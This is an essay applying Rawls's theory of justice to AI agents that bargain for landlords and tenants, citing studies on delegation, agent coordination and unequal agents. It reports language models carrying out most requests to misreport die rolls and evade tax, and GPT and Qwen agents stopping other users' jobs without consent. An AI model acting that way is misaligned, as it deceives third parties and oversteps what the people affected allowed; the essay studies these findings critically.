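*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested both principals and agents. In the basic task, participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported the results, earning from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest throughout.

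Participants were less honest when they delegated to a machine, and how much less depended on how they gave their instructions. About 75 per cent of those who had to write out what the machine should report for each roll were honest, compared with about 50 per cent of those who chose a set of examples to train it on. Among those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that cheating troubles people less morally when they can get a machine to do it without telling it how.

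An instruction like "Get me the best rent you can" is closer to the dial than to the written rules. But when participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter said they had asked for any cheating, and in the die-roll task there was no clear sign that they asked it of machines more than of people. A provider can therefore influence how honest its customers are through the way it takes their instructions. An agent that asks the landlord "Should I mention the boiler?" makes the landlord take responsibility for the answer, unlike a slider marked "assertiveness".

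The bigger difference was between human and AI agents. Köbis and colleagues paid people to act as agents and gave them a financial incentive to follow instructions. These people carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating across the die-roll task and a second task about tax evasion. Language models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task. A landlord who hires a person to carry out a dishonest plan has to overcome that person's conscience as well as their own, but with these models the second obstacle was mostly absent.

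The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced them, so the compliance rates may not hold for current agents. An explicit ban on misreporting in the particular task, added to the end of the principal's message, worked best against cheating, and general reminders about fairness worked less well. In a letting, the landlord's side writes that message, so a tenant would need the ban to be part of the model's training or of the law.

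Market pressure could make restraint less stable. In a supplementary study, participants who chose an agent based on its record preferred dishonest ones, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. On the other hand, 74 per cent of participants in the later studies said they would rather do the task themselves next time. The tasks also had no visible victim, since cheating cost the researchers a few cents or reduced a donation to the Red Cross. A landlord might be more reluctant to cheat if it left a family without heating.

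Delegation can also make people behave better, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found. In a collective-risk dilemma, members of a group pay into a common fund and may all lose their money if the fund misses its target. Each member therefore has a selfish reason to want the group to succeed, unlike a person misreporting a die roll. Whether delegation helps in a letting may depend on which of these situations the letting resembles.

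### The isolation problem

In §42 Rawls borrows a distinction from Amartya Sen between two ways cooperation can fail. In an *isolation problem*, people decide separately and each chooses sensibly given what the others do, but they all end up worse off than they could have been. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma. In an *assurance problem*, people are willing to do their part but need to be confident that others will do theirs.

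The example of the flat can illustrate both. The landlord and the tenant have a gain of 400 a month to divide. An agent is *restrained* if it follows bounded loyalty. The table shows invented monthly gains for a principal.

| | The other agent is restrained | The other agent is unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| **Own agent is restrained** | 200 | 80 |
| **Own agent is unrestricted** | 290 | 120 |

Two restrained agents split the 400 equally. Two unrestricted agents get only 240 between them, because some deals fail and both sides spend money checking each other's claims. When an unrestricted agent meets a restrained one, the unrestricted agent gets 290, the restrained one gets 80, and 30 is wasted.

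An unrestricted agent earns its principal 90 more than a restrained agent would when the other side's agent is restrained, and 40 more when it is unrestricted. Each principal therefore does better with an unrestricted agent whatever the other side does, but if everyone uses one, everyone gets 120 instead of the 200 they would get with restrained agents. This is an isolation problem, so even reliable information about the other agent will not solve it.

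A penalty can make restraint stable. If breaking the rule costs more than 90 a month on average, restraint is the better choice whatever the other side does. A regulator that catches one breach in ten would have to set the fine above 900. With an average penalty of 60, restraint is the better choice only against an agent that cheats, so the market settles where 40 per cent of agents are restrained and every principal gets 128.

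Rawls's remedy in §76 is a sense of justice, or concern for the people one would cheat. A landlord who would give up more than 90 a month to avoid deceiving a tenant isn't tempted. The die-roll experiments suggest that people would give up less to avoid deceiving someone when a machine does it for them on vague instructions.

People can sincerely approve of a rule for everyone and still want to be an exception. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found this in six online surveys of Americans about self-driving cars. In one survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants imagined riding with a relative and rated, on a scale up to 100, how likely they were to buy two kinds of car. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice both passengers and 50 for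 one that would protect them at all costs.

Regulation was unpopular too. The median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 if the government required cars to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a law might lead to more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the spread of a safer technology. A law limiting agents' loyalty might likewise put some people off using them. But the sacrifice would be much smaller, since a landlord with an honest letting agent only loses what deceit would have gained, while the car would sacrifice its owner's life. The surveys also recorded only what people said they would do about a product that almost none of them had used.

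### Turning isolation into assurance

Now suppose restrained agents show restraint only towards counterparties that pass a check. Restrained agents always pass, and an unrestricted agent passes with probability *q*. If an unrestricted agent fails the check, the restrained agent deals with it guardedly and each side gets 120, as when two unrestricted agents meet.

Against a restrained agent, an unrestricted one now gets 290 with probability *q* and 120 otherwise, an average of 120 + 170*q*. If everyone else is restrained, staying restrained gives 200, so universal restraint holds as long as

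200 > 120 + 170*q*, or *q* < 8/17 (about 0.47).

The check can therefore miss nearly half of all unrestricted agents and still do its job, provided that everyone else is restrained already. If some people are not, restraint is riskier, because a restrained agent that meets an unrestricted one gets 80 with probability *q* and 120 otherwise, an average of 120 − 40*q*. Let *x* be the share of agents that are restrained. Restraint pays better if

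200*x* + (120 − 40*q*)(1 − *x*) > (120 + 170*q*)*x* + 120(1 − *x*),

which, for *q* below 8/17, simplifies to

*x* > 40*q* / (80 − 130*q*).

At *q* = 0.2, people do better with a restrained agent once about 15 per cent of agents are restrained, and at *q* = 0.4 the threshold is 57 per cent. Below the threshold they do better with an unrestricted one, so a market where every agent is unrestricted is also stable. Checking has turned the isolation problem into an assurance problem, in which both the good outcome and the bad one can last. Rawls says in §42 that a sense of justice leads us to do our share when we believe that "sufficiently many" others will do theirs, and here that number depends heavily on the quality of the check.

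A check that sometimes fails restrained agents by mistake also weakens restraint. If each restrained agent fails one time in ten, two of them will both pass only 81 per cent of the time. In the other cases they deal on guard, so they average about 185 each instead of 200, and the limit on *q* falls from 0.47 to 0.38. At *q* = 0.2, the share of restrained agents needed to make restraint worthwhile rises from 15 to 21 per cent. At *q* = 0.4, restraint is no longer worthwhile at any share.

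In this model, a restrained agent could respond to a failed check by lying, but that would break the rule of bounded loyalty, and the victim might be an honest tenant whose agent the check had misjudged. The calculation requires only that dealing on guard leave each side with about 120, so the agent doesn't need to lie. It could always be honest and still withhold trust after a failed check, by keeping every secret it is entitled to keep and insisting on proof of whatever the other side claims.

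A restrained agent could also refuse to deal with anyone who fails, leaving both sides with nothing. The table shows, for each of the two responses, what share of agents must be restrained before restraint is worthwhile.

| Chance that an unrestricted agent passes (*q*) | Dealing on guard | Refusing to deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 46% |
| 0.4 | 57% | 51% |
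| 0.6 | Restraint never pays | 73% |

Refusing to deal punishes unrestricted agents more than dealing on guard does, so universal restraint survives until *q* reaches about 0.69. But while unrestricted agents are common, restrained agents lose much more by refusing, because they keep turning down deals. With a good check, dealing on guard is the better way to get restraint started. The figures for refusal assume that nobody who walks away finds another flat or tenant, so they overstate the losses in a busy market.

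### Losses without any cheating

The game assumes that two restrained agents realise the whole gain. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, give some reason to doubt this. They compared teams in which each user had their own agent against a single coordinator serving everyone, which resembles a shared agent. Their 77 scenarios covered a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings.

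In the computing scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers had more jobs than their joint budget could cover. A coordinator running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, while separate Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32 and 12 per cent. Much of the trouble was that agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66 per cent of the Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, compared with only 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

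The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents averaged 0.59 and Opus 5 agents never did it. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores. A researcher who wakes up to find a job gone has grounds for complaint even if the total rose, but anyone who judged the runs only by their totals would have to welcome the interference.

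Users could easily mistake other failures for bad faith. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94 to 99 per cent of completed runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in view only 47 to 67 per cent of the time when it ordered. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 per cent of them, compared with 46 per cent when rerun without the block. A user whose request disappears may well conclude that the others ignored it, and on Rawls's account, trust wears away when people draw such conclusions.

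Whether these losses make cheating more tempting depends on which outcomes they reduce. If they reduced every figure in the letting game by the same proportion, the limit would stay at 8/17, or about 0.47. If they reduced only the gains of pairs of restrained agents, from 200 to 170 each, the limit would fall to 0.29.

Separate agents did much better with a common rule. In the software queue, separate agents achieved about 80 per cent of the best possible value, and coordinators achieved a little over 90 per cent. The teams reached 97 per cent once every agent knew the order of priority and a team leader had dropped the last item. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a leader. At the clinic, where each patient had an agent, shared instructions about urgent bookings raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent.

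That is encouraging for bounded loyalty because it suggests people can keep their own agents and still avoid much of the waste if the agents share a sufficiently specific public rule. The users in these tests had fairly compatible aims, though, unlike a landlord and a tenant bargaining over rent. A rule about whose software goes first is also easier to agree on than one about who deserves the last 50 of the rent.

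### A truce or a settled commitment

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls contrasts stability "for the right reasons" with a *modus vivendi*, or truce. His example is a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Each state keeps to the treaty because breaking it would do that state more harm than good, and each would break it if circumstances changed. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century tolerated each other on similar terms, because both held that rulers should suppress heresy when they could. Rawls's test is whether the parties would still keep to the arrangement if power shifted in their favour (Lecture IV, §3).

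Restraint that depends only on checks lasts only while the checks are good enough. If a new model can fool the check 60 per cent of the time, the landlord who uses it gains by dropping restraint, as does anyone else who gets it. A sense of justice makes restraint less dependent on the check. Suppose each person would give up *g* a month to avoid having an agent that deceives people. Universal restraint then holds while *q*, the chance that an unrestricted agent passes the check, is below (80 + *g*)/170. With *g* at 30, the limit rises from 0.47 to 0.65. Once *g* is above 90, restraint holds even if every unrestricted agent passes. Putting a price on the sense of justice simplifies Rawls, who thought it changes what people want rather than acting as a fee for doing wrong, but it shows how even a modest commitment can make up for an imperfect check.

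*Three Concepts of Political Stability* (Vallier 2017) uses an agent-based model, a simulation of many interacting individuals, to distinguish three properties that Rawls's word "stability" covers. *Durability* is a high level of trust and cooperation over time. *Balance* means this level varies little in the short run. *Immunity* is the ability to withstand people who don't comply, whether they were there from the start or came in later. A market for flats could have durability and balance for years, then prove to lack immunity when somebody releases a more deceptive agent.

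Immunity is a particular worry with AI agents because one provider can change many of them at once, whereas thousands of human agents would have to change their habits separately. If 80 per cent of agents are restrained and a provider with 30 per cent of the market loosens its agents' rule, the restrained share drops to 50 per cent. At *q* = 0.2 the share needed is only 15 per cent, so people have reason to return to restraint. At *q* = 0.4 the share needed is 57 per cent, so restraint collapses. The same concentration can also help a market escape the bad outcome, since at *q* = 0.2 a provider with a fifth of the market could make restraint worthwhile just by adopting it.

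Rawls also argued that acting justly is good for the person who does it, so people in a well-ordered society would not want to lose their sense of justice. *Rawlsian Stability and the Hazards of Envy* (Manolatos 2018) lists the desires this argument relies on. People want to express themselves as free and equal, to take part in a social life that draws on everyone's talents, to keep their friendships, and to avoid the psychological strain of hypocrisy. Delegation weakens the desire to avoid hypocrisy as a motive for justice, because a landlord whose agent does all the talking doesn't have to pretend to the tenant.

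Manolatos objects to the common scholarly reading of Rawls's whole account of stability as an answer to the isolation and assurance problems, arguing that Rawls treats envy as a separate danger (§§80–82). People may do their share, know that others are doing theirs, and still resent how much more the others have. Perfect checks and universal restraint would not remove this danger, since one honest agent may still bargain far better than another.

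## Unequal agents and the strains of commitment

An honest agent that times its offers well might get a landlord 30 a month more in rent than another honest agent would for the same flat. A person whose agent negotiates poorly could get the worse deal in nearly every rent and wage negotiation over a lifetime.

Rawls's argument from the *strains of commitment* (§29) bears on whether people could agree in advance to a rule that might put them in that position. He treats the choice of principles as an agreement, and holds that people may enter an agreement only if they have reason to believe they can keep it however things turn out. The choice is final and covers a whole life. Rawls contrasts this with gambling, where someone can place a bet while intending to recover the money somehow if they lose. People who agree in good faith can't plan for a way out, because they have to accept the result.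 They can therefore agree to fewer things than they could rationally choose.

Someone might accept unrestricted loyalty hoping for a strong agent and planning to ignore the rule if the agent turns out weak, but they would then be betting on the rule rather than agreeing to it.

The argument from the strains of commitment compares principles with one another. Rawls says that if every available principle carried similar risks, the parties would have to set the problem aside. He also gives less weight to the strain on people who lose an unjust advantage, since they will know they could not have kept it anyway. The question is therefore whether a person whose agent is always weaker than the agents it meets would find that position easier to accept under some other rule.

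### Project Deal

The most direct evidence on weaker agents comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company set up a market in second-hand goods for 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting them again.

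The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest. Only one run was real, and all its agents used Opus, so nobody lost actual money through having a weaker agent. Those agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

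Anthropic estimated the effect of each model by comparing prices for the same item across runs. Opus earned $2.68 more per item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which is substantial given a median price of $12 and a mean of about $20. One person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. In the mixed runs, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic warns that the price effects may be somewhat overstated, because agents chose which deals to make and Opus may have found better opportunities.

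Participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively did no better once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices, so a person with Haiku probably couldn't have closed the gap by telling it to bargain harder. Anthropic also trains its models to be honest with the other side, so there is little reason to think deceit explains the gap. A rule of bounded loyalty would therefore probably have left most of it in place.

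### Satisfaction without knowledge

Participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked what they had bought and sold in their Opus run higher, and 11 preferred their Haiku run.

Participants learned only afterwards that different models had represented them. The survey showed them their results from all four runs side by side, which ordinary users wouldn't see, but a seller who saw $38 in one run and $65 in another could still put the difference down to luck. Participants' satisfaction therefore shows what people accept in ignorance, not that having a weaker agent is tolerable, and the publicity condition rules out such acceptance as a ground for choosing a rule.

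The survey results are also weaker than they look. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer their Opus run for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A split of 17 to 11 is consistent with no preference, but also with a fairly strong one. An average fairness rating of 4 could mean that everyone thought the deals were fair, or that opposite complaints cancelled out.

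Studies that tell people their own agent is the weaker one are hard to find. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) comes fairly close. Participants bargained in groups of three and were told that some of the others were AI, although everyone was human. One version described an autonomous AI agent and another an AI delegate acting for a person. The aim was to test whether players labelled as AI earn less, and whether the disadvantage shrinks when they represent someone. The labels concern other people's agents, so the study can't show how participants would feel about having a poor agent themselves.

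If bargainers take more from opponents they think they can exploit, a public list of who has a weak agent would harm the people on it. Publicity doesn't require such a list, only that people know the rule allows unequal agents and roughly how much worse off this leaves those with weaker ones.

At least one hidden price difference has come to light. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, describe an investigation in which 437 volunteers bought the same groceries through the delivery company Instacart. At one shop a dozen eggs cost anywhere from $3.99 to $4.79, depending on the shopper. Instacart called the price tests limited and randomised, and ended them within two weeks of the report, though a company's response to bad publicity is a poor measure of what shoppers could accept.

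A better experiment would be to repeat Project Deal, tell people which model they had and what it cost them, and then ask whether they would agree to another year of random assignment with no way of switching.

### Other measurements of unequal agents

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property, using real retail prices. To measure the cost of a weak agent, they had DeepSeek-R1 bargain with a copy of itself, then replaced one side with a weaker model. Weak sellers took in 9.5 per cent less on average, and 14 per cent less in the worst case. Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more. All these models are now well behind the best, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

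A loss stated as a percentage of the price can look small, because the two sides are dividing only part of the price. If the same figures held for the flat at a rent of 1,600, a weak agent would cost the tenant up to about 32 a month, or 16 per cent of the tenant's gain of 200. A weak agent would cost the landlord 152 a month, or about three-quarters of the landlord's gain.

Some weak agents also ignored their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded the buyer's budget in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with under 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Zhu and colleagues found the problem worst when budgets were low. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget early and then paid more than the list price. A tenant who can pay at most 1,800 a month is worse off with an agent that commits them to 1,900 than with no agent.

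*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports newer results from bargaining between firms in a supply chain. Within one family of models, the more capable model took a larger share whether it was buying or selling. Differences in capability shifted the division by about 17 percentage points, while differences in patience, meaning how little a side loses by waiting, shifted it by about 40. Between models from different companies, capability alone did not predict which would do better.

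A poor agent can also do badly even in favourable circumstances, as GPT-4o-mini did as a seller in the house sales simulated in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025). And people differ in how well they instruct an agent, a skill that *Agentic Interactions* calls "machine fluency" and treats as a new source of inequality. Anthropic acknowledges some tension between that result and its own finding that instructions made little difference.

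### How bad the weakest position is

Under bounded loyalty, a tenant with a weaker agent still gains from each deal if the agent keeps to its limit, because the landlord's agent must disclose faults and even a rent of 1,790 leaves the tenant a gain of 10. Under unrestricted loyalty, a weaker agent is also less likely to notice when the other side misleads it, so the tenant could end up worse off than if they had not taken the flat.

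Small losses also add up, and the largest thing most people sell is their own work. Nobody has shown that the percentages from Zhu and colleagues apply to everything a person negotiates. If they did, someone who earns 30,000 a year and spends 20,000 of it on things whose prices agents negotiate would lose 2,850 a year in pay and about 400 in higher prices, for a total of about 130,000 over forty years.

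Whether people could accept this in good faith is a matter of judgment. Rawls's clearest example of an unacceptable outcome is losing one's freedom for life so that others can enjoy a greater good. Losing a tenth of one's income is much less serious, and people already put up with larger gaps. But Rawls also calls it an extreme demand to ask the less fortunate to accept lower prospects over their whole lives because others gain more. People with permanently weak agents face that kind of demand, unless the inequality benefits them too.

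The strains of commitment therefore count heavily against unrestricted loyalty when agents are unequal, because unrestricted loyalty exposes some people to losses that another rule would prevent. The case against bounded loyalty is weaker and depends on how large the gap between agents is and how easily people can escape it. A tenant who can get a first-rate agent for 10 a month has little to complain about. But someone will still have the weakest agent after everyone has upgraded, so it makes more sense to limit the gap than to try to ensure that no one has the weakest agent. A shared agent removes the gap in bargaining skill, though a person who explains their needs badly may still do worse.

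### The difference principle and access to agents

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish three ways people's access to agents can differ: whether they can use one at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. They see promise in "universal basic agency", which treats access to agents as what Rawls calls a primary good, like income or opportunities. Everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be of real use, even if others had better ones. The paper leaves open how good that agent would have to be, and whether justice demands more equality in access to agents than societies now expect in access to lawyers and financial advisers.

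The difference principle doesn't require equal agents. It allows some people to have better ones if the arrangement does more for the least advantaged than any alternative. Whether it does depends largely on what people use the agents for. Nobody else loses when a rich person's agent is better at filling in forms or planning a journey, and the fees may help pay for better free agents. But when the agent is better at bargaining over rent, the extra money it gains for its principal comes from the other side.

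Suppose everyone starts with the same basic agent, and a company then sells a premium version. The income pays for improvements to the basic agent worth 60 a month to the worst-off, who also lose 40 a month by bargaining against premium agents. They are 20 a month better off overall, so this inequality is better than equality under the difference principle. If they lost 80 a month in bargaining, equality would be better.

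The difference principle also ranks unequal arrangements against each other. Under one hypothetical arrangement, people may use premium agents for everything except bargaining with someone who has a basic one. Sales of the premium version fall a little, so the improvements are worth only 55 a month, but the bargaining loss falls from 40 to 5. The worst-off are then 50 a month better off than under equality, and the principle requires this arrangement instead of unrestricted sales.

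The least advantaged are not always the people with the weakest agents, since a wealthy landlord may use a cheap one. But Sharp and colleagues expect people with few other resources to rely on agents more heavily, which would expose them more to any faults. Where agents apply for jobs on people's behalf, Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity applies. It ranks above the difference principle (§46), so higher incomes for the worst-off would not excuse an arrangement that shut them out of good jobs.

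### Lessons from unequal lawyers

Philosophers and lawyers have argued over similar remedies for unequal representation in court. Agmon (2020), in *Undercutting Justice*, starts from the usual defence of adversarial trials, that two biased arguments cancel each other out and let the judge find the truth. Agmon argues that this works only if both sides have adequate and roughly equal lawyers, and that a market in lawyers secures neither adequacy nor equality.

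In 1988 the philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed that in some civil cases between rich and poor, courts should reduce the rich side's legal resources to match the poor side's. Agmon objects that this could leave both sides with inadequate lawyers. Agmon would instead guarantee everyone a minimum level of legal resources, which would vary with the type of case and be publicly funded if necessary. The richer side would have to match the poorer side only above that minimum. Two rich opponents could still spend as much as they liked.

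Frederick Wilmot-Smith's *Equal Justice* (2019) goes further. It holds that people should share the benefits and burdens of a legal system equally unless a fair procedure leads to another result, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's summary, *'Equal Justice' by Frederick Wilmot-Smith* (2019). Wilmot-Smith would forbid people to buy their way out of publicly provided lawyers. Gilles and Friedman (2020) reply in *Examining the Case for Socialized Law* that the usual problem for poor people is having no lawyer at all. Their opponents are often the state, debt collectors or property-management companies, which win with fairly ordinary lawyers because they have so much practice and nobody argues the other side.

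That is a good argument for a guaranteed minimum agent, since a tenant with no agent may well face a property company that has one. A minimum standard could also exclude agents that overspend or reveal their principal's budget. Following Agmon, the standard could be higher for a tenancy or a job contract than for a second-hand pram. But a minimum doesn't remove the gap. Haiku was competent enough to negotiate dozens of sales, and the people it represented still got worse prices.

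A **public agent** is one way to provide the minimum. Sharp and colleagues warn that a single government provider could lock users in and weaken competition, and ask whether subsidies for private agents would work better. Independence is also a problem. Agmon notes that a lawyer's loyalty to the client protects people against the state in particular. A public agent that helped someone appeal against a benefits decision would be opposing the government that paid for it. Public funding may also fall far short. According to Gilles and Friedman, each of the hundred largest law firms in 2017 had revenues above the entire $410 million budget of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States.

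**Limits on advantage** address the gap directly. One proposal in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) is to give agents credentials, so that a person's agent deals only with others of similar ability. This could backfire badly in housing, because tenants with basic agents would have very little to choose from if the owners of most flats had strong ones. Matching the agents within each deal, as Agmon does with lawyers, would be better.

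The standard objection to such levelling down is that it makes one person worse off for the sake of equality alone. Agmon answers that in a contest the weaker side gains what the stronger side loses. The same is true of bargaining over a rent between 1,400 and 1,800, but not of searching for flats, so the limit should cover only the bargaining.

Other parts of the legal argument don't apply to rent negotiations. Equal lawyers are meant to help a court reach the right verdict. There is no correct rent for agents to discover, so the case for equal agents has to rest on how the gains are divided. Agmon also considers whether people who care more about a case should be free to spend more on it, and replies that courts exist to do justice, not to satisfy preferences. Markets do exist partly to satisfy preferences, but a tenant who badly wants a flat can show it by offering more and doesn't need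 a cleverer agent.

Software also makes it possible to give the weaker side an agent as good as the stronger side's. Wilmot-Smith worries that rich clients take the best lawyers away from everyone else, but a company with enough computing capacity can run many copies of a model at once. A letting website could give both landlords and tenants the stronger model and include the cost in its fee. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, but $18.63 when both sides had Opus. Different items changed hands in the two groups, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

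Any limit would be hard to enforce. Gilles and Friedman mention that if private lawyers were banned, rich people could still get informal advice from friends with legal training. A landlord could likewise consult a better model in private and pass its suggestions to the approved agent. Cryptographic attestation can show which model sent a message, but not whether the landlord consulted another one.

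Perfectly matching the agents would not remove differences in patience, which had the larger effect in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A tenant who has to move out by Friday is in a poor position to bargain through any agent, and a month of emergency housing might help them more than a better model.

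## How agents affect people's self-respect

A tenant with a weak agent may lose self-respect as well as money. Rawls thought the rules people openly live by affect whether they believe their own lives matter. In §67 he calls self-respect "perhaps the most important primary good" and says people in the original position would want to avoid "at almost any cost" the social conditions that undermine it.

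Rawls defines self-respect as a secure conviction that your plan of life is worth carrying out, together with confidence that you can carry it out, so far as this is within your power. A person can have one without the other. A tenant might be certain that training as a nurse in a new city is worthwhile, yet doubt that anyone there will rent them a flat.

### The attitude and its social bases

Nobody can distribute self-respect itself, because it is a conviction. Crego (2022), in *Three Kinds of Self-Respect in Rawls*, points out that Rawls later distinguished self-respect as an attitude from its *social bases*, and counted only the social bases as a primary good. Where AI agents are involved, these bases might include honest answers, an explanation when someone's application is rejected, and access to an agent that works. A rule can provide all of these and still leave some people miserable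 for reasons of their own, or fail to provide them while most people feel fine, perhaps because they don't know how the agents treat them.

People get some of the support for their self-respect from private life. They tend to value what they do when it draws on their abilities in interesting ways and when people they esteem appreciate it. Rawls thinks one community of shared interests is usually enough for this, so long as citizens also respect one another's aims in public (§67). A keen choir member, for example, can have plenty of self-respect even if she never wins a dispute over her rent.

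In public life, the main support for self-respect is equal citizenship (§82). Rawls wanted people to get their standing from having the same basic rights and liberties as everyone else, not from their share of income. If standing depended on wealth, one person could gain it only if another lost it, whereas everyone can have equal liberties at once. He admits that income may affect people's sense of worth anyway, and would let legislators take this into account when they apply the difference principle.

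Self-respect also depends on how others treat us (§29). In §51 Rawls argues that people in the original position would accept a duty of mutual respect. It requires them to try to see a situation from the other person's point of view, and to be ready to give reasons whenever their actions materially affect that person's interests. They must offer these reasons in good faith, believing them sound by standards that both sides could accept. The duty also covers small courtesies, which matter because they show that someone has noticed another person's feelings. Rawls thinks people give up little by accepting this duty compared with how much it supports their confidence in their own aims.

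The duty of mutual respect applies to individuals, so a landlord has it whether or not rules for agents belong to the basic structure. A landlord who delegates the letting to an agent still has the duty, and presumably has to choose an agent that will carry it out.

### The dispute over what Rawls meant

Many critics think Rawls confused two attitudes in his account of self-respect. They rely on a distinction from Stephen Darwall's *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977). *Recognition respect* means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person, and everyone deserves it equally. *Appraisal respect* is a good opinion of someone's character or achievements, which people earn in different degrees. A bad violinist still deserves recognition respect, but not appraisal respect for their playing. People can take either attitude towards themselves.

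The definition in §67 sounds like appraisal respect, and Darwall read it roughly that way. But equal citizenship is a form of recognition, and it isn't obvious why having the vote should convince people that their plans are good. Doppelt (2009), in *The Place of Self‐Respect in a Theory of Justice*, argues that recognition respect suits a theory of justice far better. Crego illustrates the problem with appraisal using a woman who wants to be the greatest violinist of all time but can't play the easiest songs. She will probably think little of her achievements, but it would be strange to ask society's basic institutions to make her a success. Crego adds a third attitude, confidence in the value of one's chosen plan. Someone who knows they are anyone's equal can still doubt that becoming a lawyer was worth it.

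Eyal (2005), in *‘Perhaps the most important primary good’*, thinks Rawls's confusion of self-respect with confidence in one's plans and capacities does more damage. Eyal finds in Rawls an unstated principle that each social basis of self-respect must be equal for everyone, and argues that it ranks above both of Rawls's official principles. Without the confusion, this principle pushes Rawls towards positions he would hate, such as absolute economic equality or no priority for liberty.

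Stark (2012), in *Rawlsian Self-Respect*, defends Rawls by reading him as concerned with a single belief, that one's contribution to society matters. Stark's example is Marty, who works as a chef but loves coaching football most. Marty only needs to believe that his cooking matters. He needn't think that it is better than selling houses or that it suits him especially well. Stark argues that each of the supports for self-respect that Rawls lists could plausibly produce this belief, and that Rawls's main worry was about people at the bottom of a market economy. Stark concedes that this reading departs from Rawls's stated view. It sets aside confidence in one's abilities because that confidence plays little part in Rawls's arguments.

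Schemmel (2018), in *Real self-respect and its social bases*, objects to the idea that self-respect needs constant fair treatment from others, because much of its value lies in keeping people steady when others treat them badly. In *On Egalitarian Pluralism and the Fragility of Self-Respect* (2023), Schemmel says that self-respect can be like a rubber wall that insults bounce off, rather than armour that blows gradually wear out. Unjust treatment therefore need not threaten anyone's sense of worth, but it does when it keeps people from finding out that they are others' equals, as a pervasive racist ideology can.

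These readings lead to different verdicts on the same agents. Suppose a nurse's cheap agent negotiates a salary 2,850 a year lower than a better agent would have won, and another agent then rejects the nurse's application for a flat without explanation. On the recognition reading, the unexplained rejection is more serious, because it may ignore the nurse's standing as someone to whom others owe an explanation. The lower salary matters only if the arrangement behind it gives the nurse a lesser standing.

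Stark's reading of Rawls applies more to the nurse's salary than to the rejection, because renting a flat isn't a contribution to anything. On this reading, low pay can lead people to conclude that others think little of their work, and then to think little of it themselves. The principle that Eyal finds in Rawls would be the most demanding. If a good agent is a social basis of self-respect, this principle would require everyone to have an equally good one, even where letting some people buy better agents would raise the nurse's income.

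For Schemmel, whether the two events harm the nurse's self-respect would depend on the nurse's circumstances. A nurse with supportive colleagues and a tenants' union to turn to may be angry about both events without losing self-respect. But if agents routinely told nurses that they had no right to complain, that could damage their self-respect.

The recognition reading seems the best guide to agents for the first part of Rawls's definition, because legislators can secure equal standing for everyone regardless of how well anyone bargains. But this reading leaves out confidence in one's abilities, which needs separate treatment because agents now exercise those abilities for people. Schemmel's warning also applies here, since it is easy to treat every curt message from a machine as harm to someone's self-respect.

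### An advocate for everyone

Agents could do a good deal for people's self-respect, and a well-known defence of lawyers helps to explain how. Pepper (1986), in *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role*, argues that lawyers should help clients do anything lawful, whatever the lawyers think of it. The argument rests on autonomy, equality and diversity. In a society with a great deal of law, people have to use it to run their own lives, and most can do so only through a lawyer. They therefore often need a lawyer to have what Pepper calls "first-class citizenship". Pepper objects that lawyers who turn clients away on moral grounds replace public law with their private opinions, which Calvin Warner (2021), in *The Role of Attorney Conscience*, describes as a worry about an "oligarchy of lawyers".

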